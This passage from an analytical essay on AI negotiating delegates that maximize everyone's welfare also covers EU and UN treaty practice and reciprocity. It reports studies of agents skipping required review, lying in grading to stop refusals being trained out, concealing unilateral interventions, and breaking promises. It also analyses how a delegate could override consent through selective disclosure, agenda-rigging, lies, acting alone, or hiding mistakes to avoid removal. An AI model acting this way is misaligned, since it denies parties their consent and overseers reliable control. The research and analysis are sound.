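| Anthropic | Trade for one employee, in some cases in a friendly style | Other employees' agents |

None of these studies pits partisans against a delegate that represents one side but is instructed to maximize everyone's welfare. Abdelnabi and colleagues come closest, but their agents are told to accommodate others, which they could do without giving every party equal weight.

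*Who Should Know What?* (2026) instructs a model to maximize total gains, but the model is a mediator that represents neither side. It proposes a trade to two self-interested agents, and the trade happens only if both accept. When information about the agents' values was absent or coarse, direct negotiation produced higher welfare than the mediator's proposals. The agents could learn from each other's offers, whereas the mediator had to rely on what it knew at the start, and its impartial objective did not make up for the missing information. Because the mediator had no principal, the experiment could not show whether a partisan would exploit an impartial delegate at the expense of the delegate's principal.

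A direct test would use the same model on both sides and change only one side's instructions. The delegate could be partisan, partisan but friendly, impartial, or impartial with a rule against accepting any deal that leaves its principal worse off than no deal. Comparing the friendly partisan delegate with the impartial one would separate the effect of a friendly manner from the effect of an impartial objective. Repeating the test with stronger and weaker models would show how much of any loss came from a lack of skill.

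The theory predicts the most exploitation when the counterpart knows the delegate's instructions, so experiments should include negotiations where it knows them and others where it doesn't. The counterpart should also have a chance to learn, because one that has only been told to be greedy might make an impartial delegate look safer than it is. Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models to act as exploiters, but this was much less effective than using a program trained for conquest.

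The experiment would need at least two kinds of negotiation, because the earlier calculations gave opposite results in different examples. Replacing one of two partisans with an impartial delegate lowered total welfare in the square-root example but raised it in the sale of water with private values. If models bargained as the theory predicts, detecting an unrestricted impartial delegate's gain in the water sale would take roughly 1,300 negotiations for each set of instructions, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. The MIT competition included many more negotiations than this.

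Researchers should record the welfare of each principal and any third parties, not just the delegate's share, since a smaller share may only be a concession. They should also include deals that would raise total welfare but that the counterpart's principal has good reason to refuse. The transcripts would then show whether the delegate accepted the refusal or tried to get around it, for example by making up a flood forecast.

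## Overriding: how a welfare maximizer comes to bypass the parties

An impartial delegate's objective gives no weight to the upstream cabinet's right to refuse the high dam. The delegate treats a refusal as evidence about what the parties want. If it still favors the high dam after weighing that evidence, it also treats the refusal as an obstacle.

Consent might still count indirectly, because people dislike having others decide for them, but Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that this protection is weak. Clark's argument concerns people who can correct or shut down an AI system, but it also applies to negotiations. A goal of maximizing human welfare rules out destroying the people whose welfare counts, but not manipulating the few who hold a veto, because harm to so small a group barely changes the total. If tricking the cabinet harmed each of its 20 members by the equivalent of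 $10,000 a year, the total harm would be $200,000, against a $10 million gain from the high dam.

Clark describes two kinds of goal that would prevent this. One treats consent as a constraint that no gain can outweigh. The other counts a decision as a loss to everyone who lives under it if their representatives did not freely make it. If that loss were equivalent to $3 a year for each of 5 million upstream citizens, the harm would total $15 million a year, more than the gain from the trick.

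An impartial delegate has more occasions to override the parties than a partisan does, though a partisan can be just as indifferent to consent. The impartial delegate gains from removing vetoes in general, as in the water sale, where the right to refuse lowered expected welfare. It may also override its own government to benefit foreigners, which a partisan has no reason to do.

### From selective disclosure to acting alone

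Overriding can begin with conduct that looks honest. Suppose the delegate has five flood studies and shows the cabinet only the three that favor the high dam. Every figure is true and the cabinet makes its own decision, but the delegate has chosen what the cabinet will believe. This *selective disclosure* is most tempting when the delegate knows more than the others and they can't tell what it has left out.

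A delegate can also steer the agenda. Suppose the parties trust its fairness enough to let it arrange a series of majority votes, and they rank the options as follows:

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream state | High dam | Low dam | No dam |
| Downstream state | Low dam | No dam | High dam |
| Fishing villages | No dam | High dam | Low dam |

The high dam beats the low dam by two votes to one, the low dam beats no dam, and no dam beats the high dam. If the parties first choose between the low dam and no dam, the low dam wins and then loses to the high dam. If they first choose between the high dam and no dam, no dam wins and then loses to the low dam. By choosing the order of the votes, the delegate can therefore get any result it wants when the parties vote sincerely, including the one its own government likes least.

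Lying goes further, because even a careful cabinet will reach the wrong conclusion from an inflated flood forecast. An impartial delegate's lies may be hard to detect, since they need not favor its own side. Most of the gain from the high dam goes upstream, so a cabinet that asked who benefits from the forecast would have little reason to suspect a lie.

If the upstream state's agent still refuses, the delegate can approach the cabinet directly. This may be legitimate if the agent has misrepresented the cabinet's wishes and the delegate contacts the cabinet openly. But it is overriding if the cabinet appointed the agent to handle such approaches and the delegate keeps looking for someone who will say yes.

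The most severe step is to act without consent, as when the delegate signs or builds something that a party has rejected. Chairs of treaty talks come close to this when they declare consensus over an objection. A delegate can do this only if it has the power to act alone. The downstream delegate cannot build a dam in another country, but if a treaty gave it control of a dam's gates, it could store water that the upstream cabinet had told it to release.

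Weak penalties make all of these steps more attractive, and penalties that deter a partisan may not deter an impartial delegate. If the downstream state had to pay the upstream state $20 million for a proven lie, their combined total would not change, so the payment would not deter a delegate that values a dollar equally whichever state receives it. The delegate would count it as a loss if discovery destroyed the treaty or made later agreements harder to reach.

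### How overconfidence makes overriding look beneficial

Leaving aside the risk of discovery, a welfare maximizer overrides a refusal when this is positive:

*p* × gain if it is right − (1 − *p*) × loss if it is wrong

Here *p* is the probability that the delegate's preferred option is better. Suppose the high dam would add $10 million a year if the delegate is right, but would do $60 million of harm if the delegate has misjudged what the burial ground means to people. Overriding then has positive expected value only if *p* is above 6/7, or about 86%.

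Suppose the delegate's proposals turn out to be beneficial 95% of the time. The cabinet is a useful but imperfect judge that refuses 90% of harmful proposals and 20% of beneficial ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 950 are beneficial and the cabinet refuses 190 of them. It also refuses 45 of the 50 harmful ones. Only 190 of the 235 refused proposals are therefore beneficial, or 81%, so overriding a refusal does harm on average. The calculation looks different to a delegate that ignores the refusal or starts out too confident:

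| Delegate's reasoning | Its estimate of *p* after the refusal | Its estimate of the value of overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 95% and learns from the refusal | 81% | −$3.4 million |
| Starts at 95% and ignores the refusal | 95% | +$6.5 million |
| Starts at 99% and learns from the refusal | 96% | +$7.0 million |

If the true starting figure is 95%, an error of four percentage points makes a loss of $3.4 million look like a gain of $7 million. The delegate's good record is misleading here because the delegate considers overriding only when someone has refused, and people are more likely to refuse its mistakes. Harmful proposals make up 5% of all its proposals but 19% of those the cabinet turns down.

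### Helpful agents that skip a review

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied what AI agents do when they can't get a required approval. Two copies of the same model worked on separate coding tasks in a shared workspace, with no shared reward. Each could edit only its own files and had to send requests for other changes to a reviewer. In the main benchmark, the reviewer was available for the first two tasks and unavailable for the next ten. During those ten, one agent often needed a change to a file that the other owned. The owner could make the change without review, which the researchers called a favor, but this broke the intended procedure.

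Across four models, at least one favor occurred in 58.8% of runs on the main benchmark and in 95% of runs on a second one based on real software projects. Owners explicitly refused in only 1.4% of tasks on the main benchmark. Some tasks were traps in which the obvious change would break an absent team's service, although a safe alternative always existed. On those tasks, 43.7% of favors harmed the absent team. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and between 25% and 75% for the other three models.

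Choudhury and colleagues then tested different rules on one of the models, GPT-6 Luna:

| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Favors on trap tasks that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 86% | 45% |
| Request changes only from the reviewer | 61% | 44% |
| Edit only what your own task requires | 0% | None occurred |
| No shared message channel | 20% | 33% |

The rule about whom to ask stopped agents from asking each other directly, but owners saw the requests to the reviewer and volunteered to help. Limiting what the owners could do stopped these favors completely. It also left the other agents' tasks unfinished, since they could not be completed without the missing approval. This suggests that limiting what a negotiating delegate may do without consent is more effective than instructing it to seek consent through the proper channel.

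When agents learned which services their earlier changes had broken, the harmful share of favors on trap tasks fell from 44% to between 21% and 26%, but favors became slightly more common. A better-informed delegate might likewise cause less harm when it overrides the parties, but override them no less often.

The experiment came closest to an impartial mandate in a test that gave owners only four turns per task instead of the usual fifteen. Favors disappeared, but they returned in 87% of tasks when agents were instructed to help the other agent when possible. However, these agents were not told to maximize everyone's welfare, and the reviewer was absent and so never refused approval. The study therefore measures how readily agents act without approval, but does not test whether they would defy a refusal.

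### Deception and intervention for a cause

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to lying for the common good. Models read transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would assist mass surveillance. They had to judge only whether the AI had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was no. But the prompt warned that this answer would help train such refusals out of future models.

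Claude Mythos Preview gave the false answer 85.6% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that the false answer would discourage refusals, the rate fell to 16.7%. Four other Claude models gave the false answer in 62–83% of cases under the original prompt. In some of their written reasoning, they acknowledged the true answer and then rejected it because of its effect on training. Defining the labels more strictly greatly reduced false answers, as did adding an explicit option to decline. With that option, the rate still ranged from about 4% for Mythos Preview to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

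Lynch and colleagues also report cases that resemble the later steps of overriding. In one simulation, an agent discovered that its user was defrauding investors and warned them after the user had told it to stop. In another, agents objected to an AI experiment on welfare grounds, and many blocked or altered it without permission. Most of those agents told the research team, but Gemini 3.1 Pro often concealed what it had done. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules both call for an agent in this position to raise concerns or refuse to continue, not to intervene on its own.

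The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates don't estimate how often models fail this way in ordinary use. The judging task used transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so it can't rank developers. The task still shows that a model may give a false answer to protect a result it considers morally important, even when it could openly decline. None of the models was negotiating or had a mandate to maximize total welfare.

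Models also break promises for the benefit of a group, though less often than for their own. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) assigned public promises to nine models in six simple games and then let them act differently in private. Models broke their promises 27.7% of the time when doing so would help the group without benefiting themselves, 38.4% when it would benefit them at the group's expense, and 72.9% when it would benefit them without harming the group. Most of the altruistic cases came from a fishing game in which models caught fewer fish than they had announced, a deception few people would object to. The instructions also told models to maximize their own payoff, so an impartial mandate might produce a different pattern.

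Research on white lies is less relevant. *TactfulToM* (2025) tests whether models understand them, and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) instructs models to tell helpful and malicious lies, so neither shows when a model would choose to deceive someone for a good cause.

### Mistaking a measure for welfare

A delegate that overrides a refusal relies on its own measure of welfare. The Social Welfare Function Leaderboard gives some reason to doubt how well models balance competing parts of such a measure. Language models assigned tasks to smaller models, and Shi and colleagues multiplied a score for equal distribution by a score for efficiency, the number of successful answers relative to cost. The best model scored 30.1. A simple rule that gave each task to the smaller model that had received the fewest scored 36.5, and random assignment scored 27.6, better than 15 of the 20 models.

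The models distributed tasks much less equally than random assignment did, yet the most efficient model was only 57% as efficient as a simple rule that favored the best performers. One reason was that several models that rank highly as chatbots relied too much on recipients' initial ability ratings and too little on their actual performance. When models had to give shorter explanations, their allocations became more efficient and less equal.

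The recipients in this experiment could not refuse a decision, so the results show what models do when they have the power to act alone, but not whether they would seize that power. Shi and colleagues call the models utilitarian, but they define efficiency as output per unit of cost, which isn't the same as the recipients' welfare.

Whether models favor output depends on the setting. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that they favored equal distribution over patient benefit in medical dilemmas. They also prioritized autonomy when the patient was the decision-maker, the patient's welfare when a clinician was, and justice when a committee was. The weight a delegate gives to consent may therefore depend on whom its instructions present as the decision-maker. An instruction to decide what is best for everyone could reduce that weight without mentioning consent.

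A sensible measure of welfare can rise without any real improvement. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had models write programs to control players in two simulated environments with shared resources, and tracked how the group was doing with measures such as efficiency, equality and sustainability. When asked to look for exploits, Claude Opus 4.6 found ways to break the simulation's rules that multiplied one player's reward by up to 59 while the measured social outcomes also improved. Gallego saw no such exploits in ordinary runs, where showing models the social measures often led to better cooperation.

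On the river, a delegate that measured welfare by income from farms and turbines would miss the burial ground entirely.

### Whether overriding is ever justified

The utilitarian case for overriding begins with people who have no veto. Suppose the high dam would prevent floods that drown villagers, and the upstream cabinet rejects it as a favor to one landowner. Respecting the cabinet's refusal would protect its consent but let villagers drown in floods they never agreed to. Governments also tax and regulate people who object, and most people accept this when the benefits are large enough. On this view, consent matters because it usually leads to better results, so a delegate shouldn't require it when it clearly doesn't.

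Contractualists reply that a decision's legitimacy depends partly on consent. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contract as an agreement, free from "deception, manipulation or coercion", that people join because each expects to do better than with their best alternative. A large gain for one party cannot make up for imposing a loss on another, because the second party would not have joined. Ideally, everyone whom the decision affects would take part in the negotiation, so the villagers would have a seat instead of a delegate deciding for all three parties.

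Real negotiations among everyone affected are often too slow or expensive, so Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach. A system could follow an established rule, simulate the negotiation, or maximize welfare using agreed weights for each person. They suggest equal weights as a reasonable default, and an impartial delegate would then be one way to approximate the agreement. The system should spend more effort when the stakes are high or the case is unusual.

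Their experiment shows how far this can depart from actual consent. They wrote 240 cases for AI agents, half of them hard cases in which breaking a rule would benefit everyone. One example is opening an absent colleague's protected file without permission. They counted breaking the rule as correct when the person the rule protects would have agreed. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right by this standard, while models that followed rules did poorly on the hard cases.

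This consent is hypothetical, so its value depends on how well the agent predicts what people would say. In the helpful-agent experiment, an owner might have assumed that the missing reviewer would approve a favor. On trap tasks, that assumption would have been wrong for 43.7% of the favors, because the reviewer approved only changes that did not harm the absent team. Hypothetical consent is even harder to defend after the cabinet has said no. If the delegate believes the cabinet would agree if it understood the figures, it should show the cabinet the figures and ask again. Levine and colleagues themselves consider actual bargaining crucial in new situations with many parties, which would include most treaties.

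The same dispute arises when an AI serves only one person. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of when a system may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. *Position* (2026), which favors training models to improve users' well-being, recommends transparency, reversibility and a right to override the system. Requiring reversibility rules out a dam but might allow a one-season trial of new water releases.

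A utilitarian can also defend vetoes on grounds of self-doubt. Clark notes that an agent unsure of its goal or its competence can prefer to leave people able to stop it, provided they are reasonably good judges and the agent knows how uncertain it is. In the dam example, if the delegate carried out all 1,000 proposals regardless of the cabinet's answer, the average gain would be $6.5 million. If it accepted every refusal, the average would rise to $7.3 million, because it would lose 190 beneficial dams worth $10 million each but avoid 45 harmful ones that cost $60 million each.

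This defense depends on the quality of the refusals. If the cabinet rejected half of all beneficial dams instead of a fifth, accepting its refusals would yield only $4.5 million on average, and the delegate would do better to ignore them. A contractualist would still object to ignoring them, because the cabinet has a right to refuse even if it uses that right badly.

Self-doubt also offers no protection when the delegate is confident but wrong, like the one that started at 99%. A utilitarian designer who cannot check the delegate's confidence may therefore prefer to bind it in advance to accept refusals, much as a policy of refusing threats must hold even when giving in looks better. The delegate would then accept some bad refusals too, including the one the cabinet made as a favor to the landowner.

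## Treaty practice: officials charged with the common interest

Governments often appoint an official to look after the common interest in talks where every state pursues its own. They must also decide what that official may do when a state refuses to agree. The European Union (EU) has a permanent body with such a mandate, and most treaty conferences elect a chair. Their record shows how much an impartial mandate affects the way its holder behaves, and what happens when a state objects.

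### An impartial mandate in the European Commission

The European Commission proposes the EU's laws and manages much of its budget. Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union (European Union, 2008, consolidated version) requires the Commission to promote the Union's general interest. National governments put forward the commissioners, but commissioners may not take instructions from them. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also forbids governments to try to influence commissioners in their work.

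Gehring and Schneider (2018), in *Towards the Greater Good?*, examined whether commissioners' home countries receive more money anyway. They focused on the commissioners for agriculture, who have sole responsibility for a fund that makes up the largest part of the EU budget. When a country provided the commissioner, its share of the whole budget rose by an average of one percentage point, or €850 million a year. For a country that would otherwise receive 5% of the budget, that is a fifth more.

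Before their commissioners took office, these countries' shares followed a similar path to those of other countries, which makes it more likely that the appointment caused the increase. But countries did not get the post at random, and a government might press hardest for it when it expects to benefit. The result also may not apply to commissioners without a large fund to distribute.

A commissioner can favor their own country without taking any instructions, perhaps because they understand its farmers' problems best or hope for a political career at home. The extra money their country receives comes out of other countries' shares, so global welfare need not fall, but an impartial official would not have chosen that allocation unless the money did more good there. An upstream government would have similar grounds for doubting a downstream government's AI delegate, even one instructed to serve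 everyone.

### What the chair of a conference controls

A conference chair usually comes from one of the participating states but is expected to serve all of them, much like an impartial delegate. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explains why states accept this arrangement. When many states negotiate over many issues, the agenda becomes unmanageable. Each state also hides what it would accept, so worthwhile deals can fail, as in the earlier water sale.

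States therefore give the chair unusual control. The chair decides the order of topics, the format of meetings and who speaks, and sums up what the states have agreed. In private meetings, states tell the chair how far they would compromise. The chair can then replace the competing proposals with a single text, which becomes the basis for all further bargaining.

The same powers let a chair favor one side. Suppose the river states will build the low dam, which would bring each of them $50 million a year, unless they agree on something better. The high dam would bring the upstream state $90 million and the downstream state $20 million before any payment between them. The upstream state would therefore pay up to $40 million for the high dam, and the downstream state would accept $30 million or more. A chair who knows both limits could write a payment of $31 million or $39 million into the text,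 and both states would sign. Each state knows only its own limit, so neither could tell that the chair had steered $8 million a year to one side.

Tallberg expects chairs to do this when they can, and argues that the conference's rules determine how far they can go. Under unanimity, the chair has to set the payment between $30 million and $40 million. If two votes out of three were enough, the chair could win over the fishing villages and set it below $30 million. States can also elect a chair whose country has moderate views or little at stake, limit the chair's term, or appoint co-chairs who watch each other.

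Some organizations instead appoint an international official as chair. Tallberg thinks such officials are less likely to favor a particular country, but they have preferences of their own, usually for their organization's ideals. On any one issue, this favors the parties that want the most ambitious agreement. An impartial delegate has a similar leaning, because it seeks the deal with the largest total gain even if some parties would be content with less.

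Tallberg also sets out a rival theory, in which chairs follow a norm of neutrality because they think it right, and lose their influence if they break it. His article does not test the two theories against each other. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, argue that a chair in climate negotiations needs the parties' consent to go beyond managing procedure and act as a mediator. In their view, negotiators give that consent if they trust the chair's ability and believe the chair is working honestly for all of them.

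### A chair and a computer model at the Law of the Sea conference

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, had to decide who could mine the deep seabed and what miners would pay. The seabed beyond national waters was to be the "common heritage of mankind". Developing countries wanted large payments to an international authority that would share the proceeds, while industrialized countries, whose companies had the mining technology, wanted small ones.

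Tommy Koh, Singapore's ambassador, chaired the group that negotiated the payments. Singapore had no seabed miners and no mines on land that would compete with them, so it fitted Tallberg's description of a country with little at stake. In *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*, Koh recalls that negotiating among 164 states was difficult, if not impossible, but that the conference opposed creating smaller groups. He worked around this by holding informal private meetings. About 140 delegations met in the full group, about 30 in a group of experts, and only four in the final negotiations: Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan, representing the developing countries, and the United States.

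The two sides disagreed partly because they did not know how much a mining company could afford to pay. In one often-told episode, India proposed that companies pay $60 million per site before mining began, and the United States wanted no initial fee. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model of a seabed mine's costs and revenues. It showed that paying that much years before a mine earned anything could make mining unprofitable. It also showed that companies could afford some initial fee, contrary to what American negotiators had heard from the industry, and both sides changed their positions.

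Developing countries had some reason to distrust the model, because it came from an American university and a US government program had helped pay for it. But delegates could question the researchers and try out their own proposals. Koh credits nongovernmental organizations with bringing independent experts to meet delegates and helping developing countries close the gap in knowledge.

In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) draws on this case and three others to argue that a model that appears independent and credible can help the parties understand the problem and identify joint gains. Negotiators can also leave an entrenched position by saying that the analysis convinced them, without conceding to an opponent. A model is less likely to help when the dispute is about values. The MIT model could estimate how a fee would affect a company's profits, but not how much of those profits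 was owed to humanity.

The resulting deal let mining companies choose between two payment schedules. Under the first, they would pay 5% of the value of the metals for ten years and 12% after that. Under the second, they would pay 2%, later rising to 4%, plus a share of profits that started at 35% and could reach 70% for a very profitable mine. A company that feared low profits could choose the second schedule and pay less in bad years.

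Koh had negotiated with Jimmy Carter's administration, but Ronald Reagan's reopened the deal in 1981. Koh, by then president of the whole conference, could not bring the United States back. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the convention, which passed by 130 to 4 with 17 abstentions. As Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) recount, the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany and Italy rejected the seabed regime. A 1994 agreement rewrote the regime and discarded the payment schedules before anyone had paid under them. The United States has still not joined the convention.

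A chair can therefore persuade the negotiators without persuading the governments that must ratify the treaty. An AI delegate might make the same mistake with the agent of an upstream government whose cabinet is about to change.

The 1994 agreement left the International Seabed Authority, which regulates seabed mining, to set new payments. A team from MIT (2022) again supplied a model and asked what would make the payments fair. The team's criteria included raising revenue for the common heritage and giving seabed mining no advantage or disadvantage relative to mining on land.

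This time there were four financial models. DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) describes African, Chinese and German models alongside MIT's. The African model assumed a cobalt value nearly 30% above the next highest prediction, apparently because of a price spike that had since reversed. The Chinese model supported a royalty of no more than 2%. The MIT model also calculated royalties at a different stage of production from the other three.

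The rules for mining were still under negotiation in March 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–19 March 2026* (2026). Competing models are one of many possible reasons for the delay, but they make it harder for any single model to serve as common ground. AI could worsen this problem by making it easy for every government to produce a detailed model whose assumptions suit it.

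### Adopting a decision over an objection

The "Gentlemen's Agreement" at Koh's conference delayed votes. Delegates first had to decide that they had exhausted all efforts to agree. A cooling-off period followed, in which the president tried again to reach agreement, and any vote required two days' notice. The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule for most substantive decisions, so they rely on consensus. When one country objects, the president of the conference must either let the decision fail or declare that consensus exists anyway.

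At Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of countries objected to the main agreement, so the conference only "took note" of it. A year later at Cancún, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, presided over talks on a package that included a new climate fund and a formal record of countries' emissions pledges. In the early hours of December 11, 2010, Bolivia's negotiator, Pablo Solón, objected in the final session, arguing that the pledges were far too weak and would allow disastrous warming. Espinosa replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and did not give one country a veto. She promised to record Bolivia's position, then brought down the gavel to loud applause.

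Bolivia had a strong legal argument. In diplomacy, consensus usually means that nobody formally objects, and the Law of the Sea Convention defines it this way for certain decisions of the Seabed Authority's council. Espinosa's defenders could answer that the climate convention contains no such definition. Under its draft rules of procedure, which the parties apply provisionally, the president's ruling on a point of order also stands unless a majority overturns it. A lone objector therefore has little recourse if a majority supports the president's finding of consensus.

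The package took effect, and the fund now finances projects in developing countries. Bolivia spoke of going to the International Court of Justice but did not bring a case. Mexico and Papua New Guinea later proposed allowing votes as a last resort, which would have removed the need to stretch the meaning of consensus, but the other parties did not adopt the change.

The next use of the method did clearer harm. At Doha in 2012, the president quickly declared the adoption of new emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol while Russia was trying to object. At a meeting in Bonn the following June, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus responded by refusing to approve the agenda of one of the convention's two permanent negotiating bodies, because they wanted a discussion of how the conference took decisions. That body lost almost its entire two-week session. The Doha targets also needed ratification by 144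 countries, and they entered into force on December 31, 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

At the Baku climate conference in November 2024, developing countries sought $1.3 trillion a year in climate finance. The final text set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead, and called on everyone to work toward the larger figure. The conference president, Mukhtar Babayev of Azerbaijan, opened the item and gaveled the decision through within seconds. India's delegate, Chandni Raina, then said that India had asked to speak before the adoption and been ignored. She called the process stage-managed and said India opposed the text. Several countries supported her, but the decision stood.

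The legal argument is different here because India objected after the gavel. If consensus means that nobody objects at the moment of decision, Babayev could say that nobody had. But that defense depends on the president's control over who speaks. If a president knows that a country wants to object and does not call on it, the country's silence is not evidence that it agrees.

In both cases the presidents came close to overriding, as defined earlier, although they may have been protecting their reputations as hosts as well as the common interest. In their defense, a failed conference would have hurt countries that had no veto to bargain with. At Baku, many delegates also expected worse terms the following year, after Donald Trump returned to office.

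India, however, could have preferred $300 billion to no deal and still objected in the hope of winning more, as any negotiator may. The quick gavel took away this leverage. An impartial delegate that calculates that a deal leaves everyone better off than no deal may think it has respected the participation constraint, when it has removed a party's power to hold out for better terms.

The dispute continued after the Baku decision. When negotiators met in Bonn in June 2025, a group of developing countries that includes India held up the agenda by demanding talks on developed countries' duty to provide public finance. Later that year, the conference at Belém in Brazil set up a two-year work program that covers this duty. The $300 billion goal remained in place.

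### The EU's offer of a deeper emissions cut

The EU tried conditional generosity in climate negotiations. In March 2007, its leaders committed to cutting EU emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to cut 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed according to their responsibilities and capabilities. The 20% target was already law when the Copenhagen conference opened in December 2009.

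The EU did not get the commitments it asked for in its offer. The United States pledged to cut emissions by about 17% from 2005 levels, which would have put them only 3–4% below 1990 levels. Canada's pledge would have left its emissions slightly above 1990 levels. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of the Copenhagen deal in a meeting without the EU. In early 2010, the EU repeated its offer on the same terms, and it never raised its 2020 target to 30%.

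The extra cut was a small reward for other countries. The EU's emissions in 1990 were about 5.6 billion tonnes, so ten percentage points came to 560 million tonnes a year, or roughly 1% of the world total. A large emitter would have had to make expensive changes at home in return for its share of the benefit from that 1%. No country could secure the cut alone, since the condition applied to all of them together. Australia, Japan and Norway had also made deeper cuts conditional on what others did, so several governments were waiting for one another.

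The condition was also vague. "Comparable" could refer to the percentage cut, the cost or the cut per person, and the EU's leaders had not committed to a formula. Without one, a country could not be sure that its pledge would be enough, and the EU would have difficulty showing that it wasn't.

The condition protected the EU from making the deeper cut only to see others do less in response, the problem of leakage described earlier. But it also meant giving up a cut that might have been worth making anyway. In 2010, after the recession had reduced emissions, the Commission estimated that reaching 30% would cost €81 billion a year by 2020, only €11 billion more than its original estimate for 20%. Some member states, including Poland, opposed going further, so the condition was not the only reason the EU refused.

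An impartial delegate in the EU's position would have been tempted to make the deeper cut after the talks failed, because the benefit to the world might still have exceeded the cost. If other governments had expected this, they would have had no reason to meet the condition. The EU's internal divisions may have made its offer more credible than an impartial delegate's would have been. This is one case, and other countries might have refused even a precise offer with a larger reward.

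### Which safeguards would carry over to an AI delegate

The right to refuse ratification protected states most reliably. Neither Koh nor the 130 countries that voted for the Law of the Sea Convention could bind the United States to it. At Doha, the president could declare new targets adopted but could not make Russia accept them. The decisions at Cancún and Baku needed no ratification, so a disputed ruling was enough to bring them into effect.

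A government can keep the same protection by letting its AI delegate negotiate but not sign. However, this can be slow. The Law of the Sea Convention took twelve years to enter into force, and a firm may use AI delegates precisely to avoid reviewing each deal. In Project Deal, for example, Anthropic's employees could not step in once their agents began trading.

Impartial officials also usually lack a vote on the final decision. The Commission proposes most EU laws, but ministers and the European Parliament decide whether to pass them. The Commission still has considerable influence, because ministers must generally be unanimous to amend its proposal against its wishes. An AI delegate that drafts the text has similar influence even if it cannot accept the final terms.

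The EU's treaties require legal acts to state their reasons, so that courts and governments can challenge them. Reasons are easier to challenge when others can rerun the analysis, as delegates could with the MIT model. A written explanation from an AI delegate is weaker evidence, since it may not describe what produced the decision. The delegate's forecasts and calculations would be more useful to the other side, if it disclosed all of them, not just the favorable ones.

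Removal is a blunter safeguard. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission if two-thirds of the votes cast, and a majority of all its members, are in favor. In 1999, the Commission under Jacques Santer resigned after independent experts reported mismanagement and favoritism. One of its members, Édith Cresson, had arranged a Commission post for a personal acquaintance. In 2006, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Cresson had breached her duties, but let her keep her pension.

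The threat of removal influences people partly because they value their careers and reputations, which an AI delegate may not have. If the delegate wants only to maximize global welfare, it will care about removal to the extent that a successor might do less good, and that concern could give it a reason to hide its mistakes. Removing it may also achieve little if its replacement is another copy of the same model.

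The largest difference is who makes the appointment. All the parties elect a conference chair, and the EU's member states have all accepted the Commission's mandate by treaty. The downstream government alone chooses its impartial delegate, writes its instructions and can replace it. The upstream state has no comparable reason to tell the delegate its own limits or to let the delegate draft the text. It could ask for a say in the appointment, but the delegate would then be closer to a mediator.

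AI delegates have one advantage over officials because outsiders can test them before they take office. Gehring and Schneider had to infer officials' favoritism from past budgets, but the upstream state could give the downstream delegate thousands of invented disputes, swap the names of the two countries, and see whether the proposed terms changed. A delegate that recognized the test might behave better in it than in the real talks, so the upstream state would still need its right to refuse.

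## Making cooperation conditional: reciprocity, contracts and mediators

An impartial delegate that cooperates whatever its counterpart does gives a partisan no reason to cooperate in return. Several remedies make cooperation conditional, either through the delegate's own conduct or through an arrangement that binds both sides. These remedies do less to stop a delegate from overriding the parties. Preventing that mostly requires limits on what the delegate may do.

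### Reciprocity

A reciprocal delegate starts by cooperating, answers a defection with one of its own, and forgives when the other side cooperates again. The best-known strategy of this kind is *tit-for-tat*, which copies the counterpart's last move. Reciprocity needs repeated dealings in which each side can observe the other's conduct. It also works poorly if both sides know which round is the last, because neither can punish a defection in that round.

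Suppose the two river states decide every summer whether to restrain their water use or overdraw. Each gets 2 if both restrain and 1 if both overdraw. If only one overdraws, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. After each summer, the arrangement continues with probability δ. At δ = 0.8, it lasts five summers on average, so a partisan facing tit-for-tat expects 10 from restraint. If it always overdraws, it gets 3 in the first summer and 1 in each of the four others, for a total of 7. Restraint pays as long as

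2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ 0.5

Forgiveness matters because players can mistake cooperation for defection. If a faulty gauge makes one state appear to have overdrawn, two strict tit-for-tat players will take turns overdrawing, and each will average 1.5 instead of 2. A delegate can break this cycle by sometimes overlooking a defection. But a partisan gains 1 by overdrawing and loses 2 the next summer if the delegate retaliates, so at δ = 0.8 the delegate can overlook at most three defections in eight without making overdrawing profitable.

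An impartial delegate should compare policies across summers. If it judged each summer separately, it would never retaliate, because retaliation lowers that summer's total from 3 to 2. But if it always restrains, a partisan always overdraws, and the expected total is 15. Tit-for-tat raises the total to 20 if the counterpart responds to it, but lowers it to 11 if the counterpart overdraws regardless. By our calculation, the delegate should therefore choose tit-for-tat if it thinks the counterpart is more than 44% likely to respond.

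Language models can adjust their concern for others in a similar way. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) estimated an altruism weight like θ from the play of Gemini agents in repeated games. The weight fell to near zero as soon as a counterpart stopped cooperating, and it also declined as the last round approached. One of the prompts included an instruction to punish exploitation, so the pattern may partly reflect that instruction.

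### Training models to reciprocate

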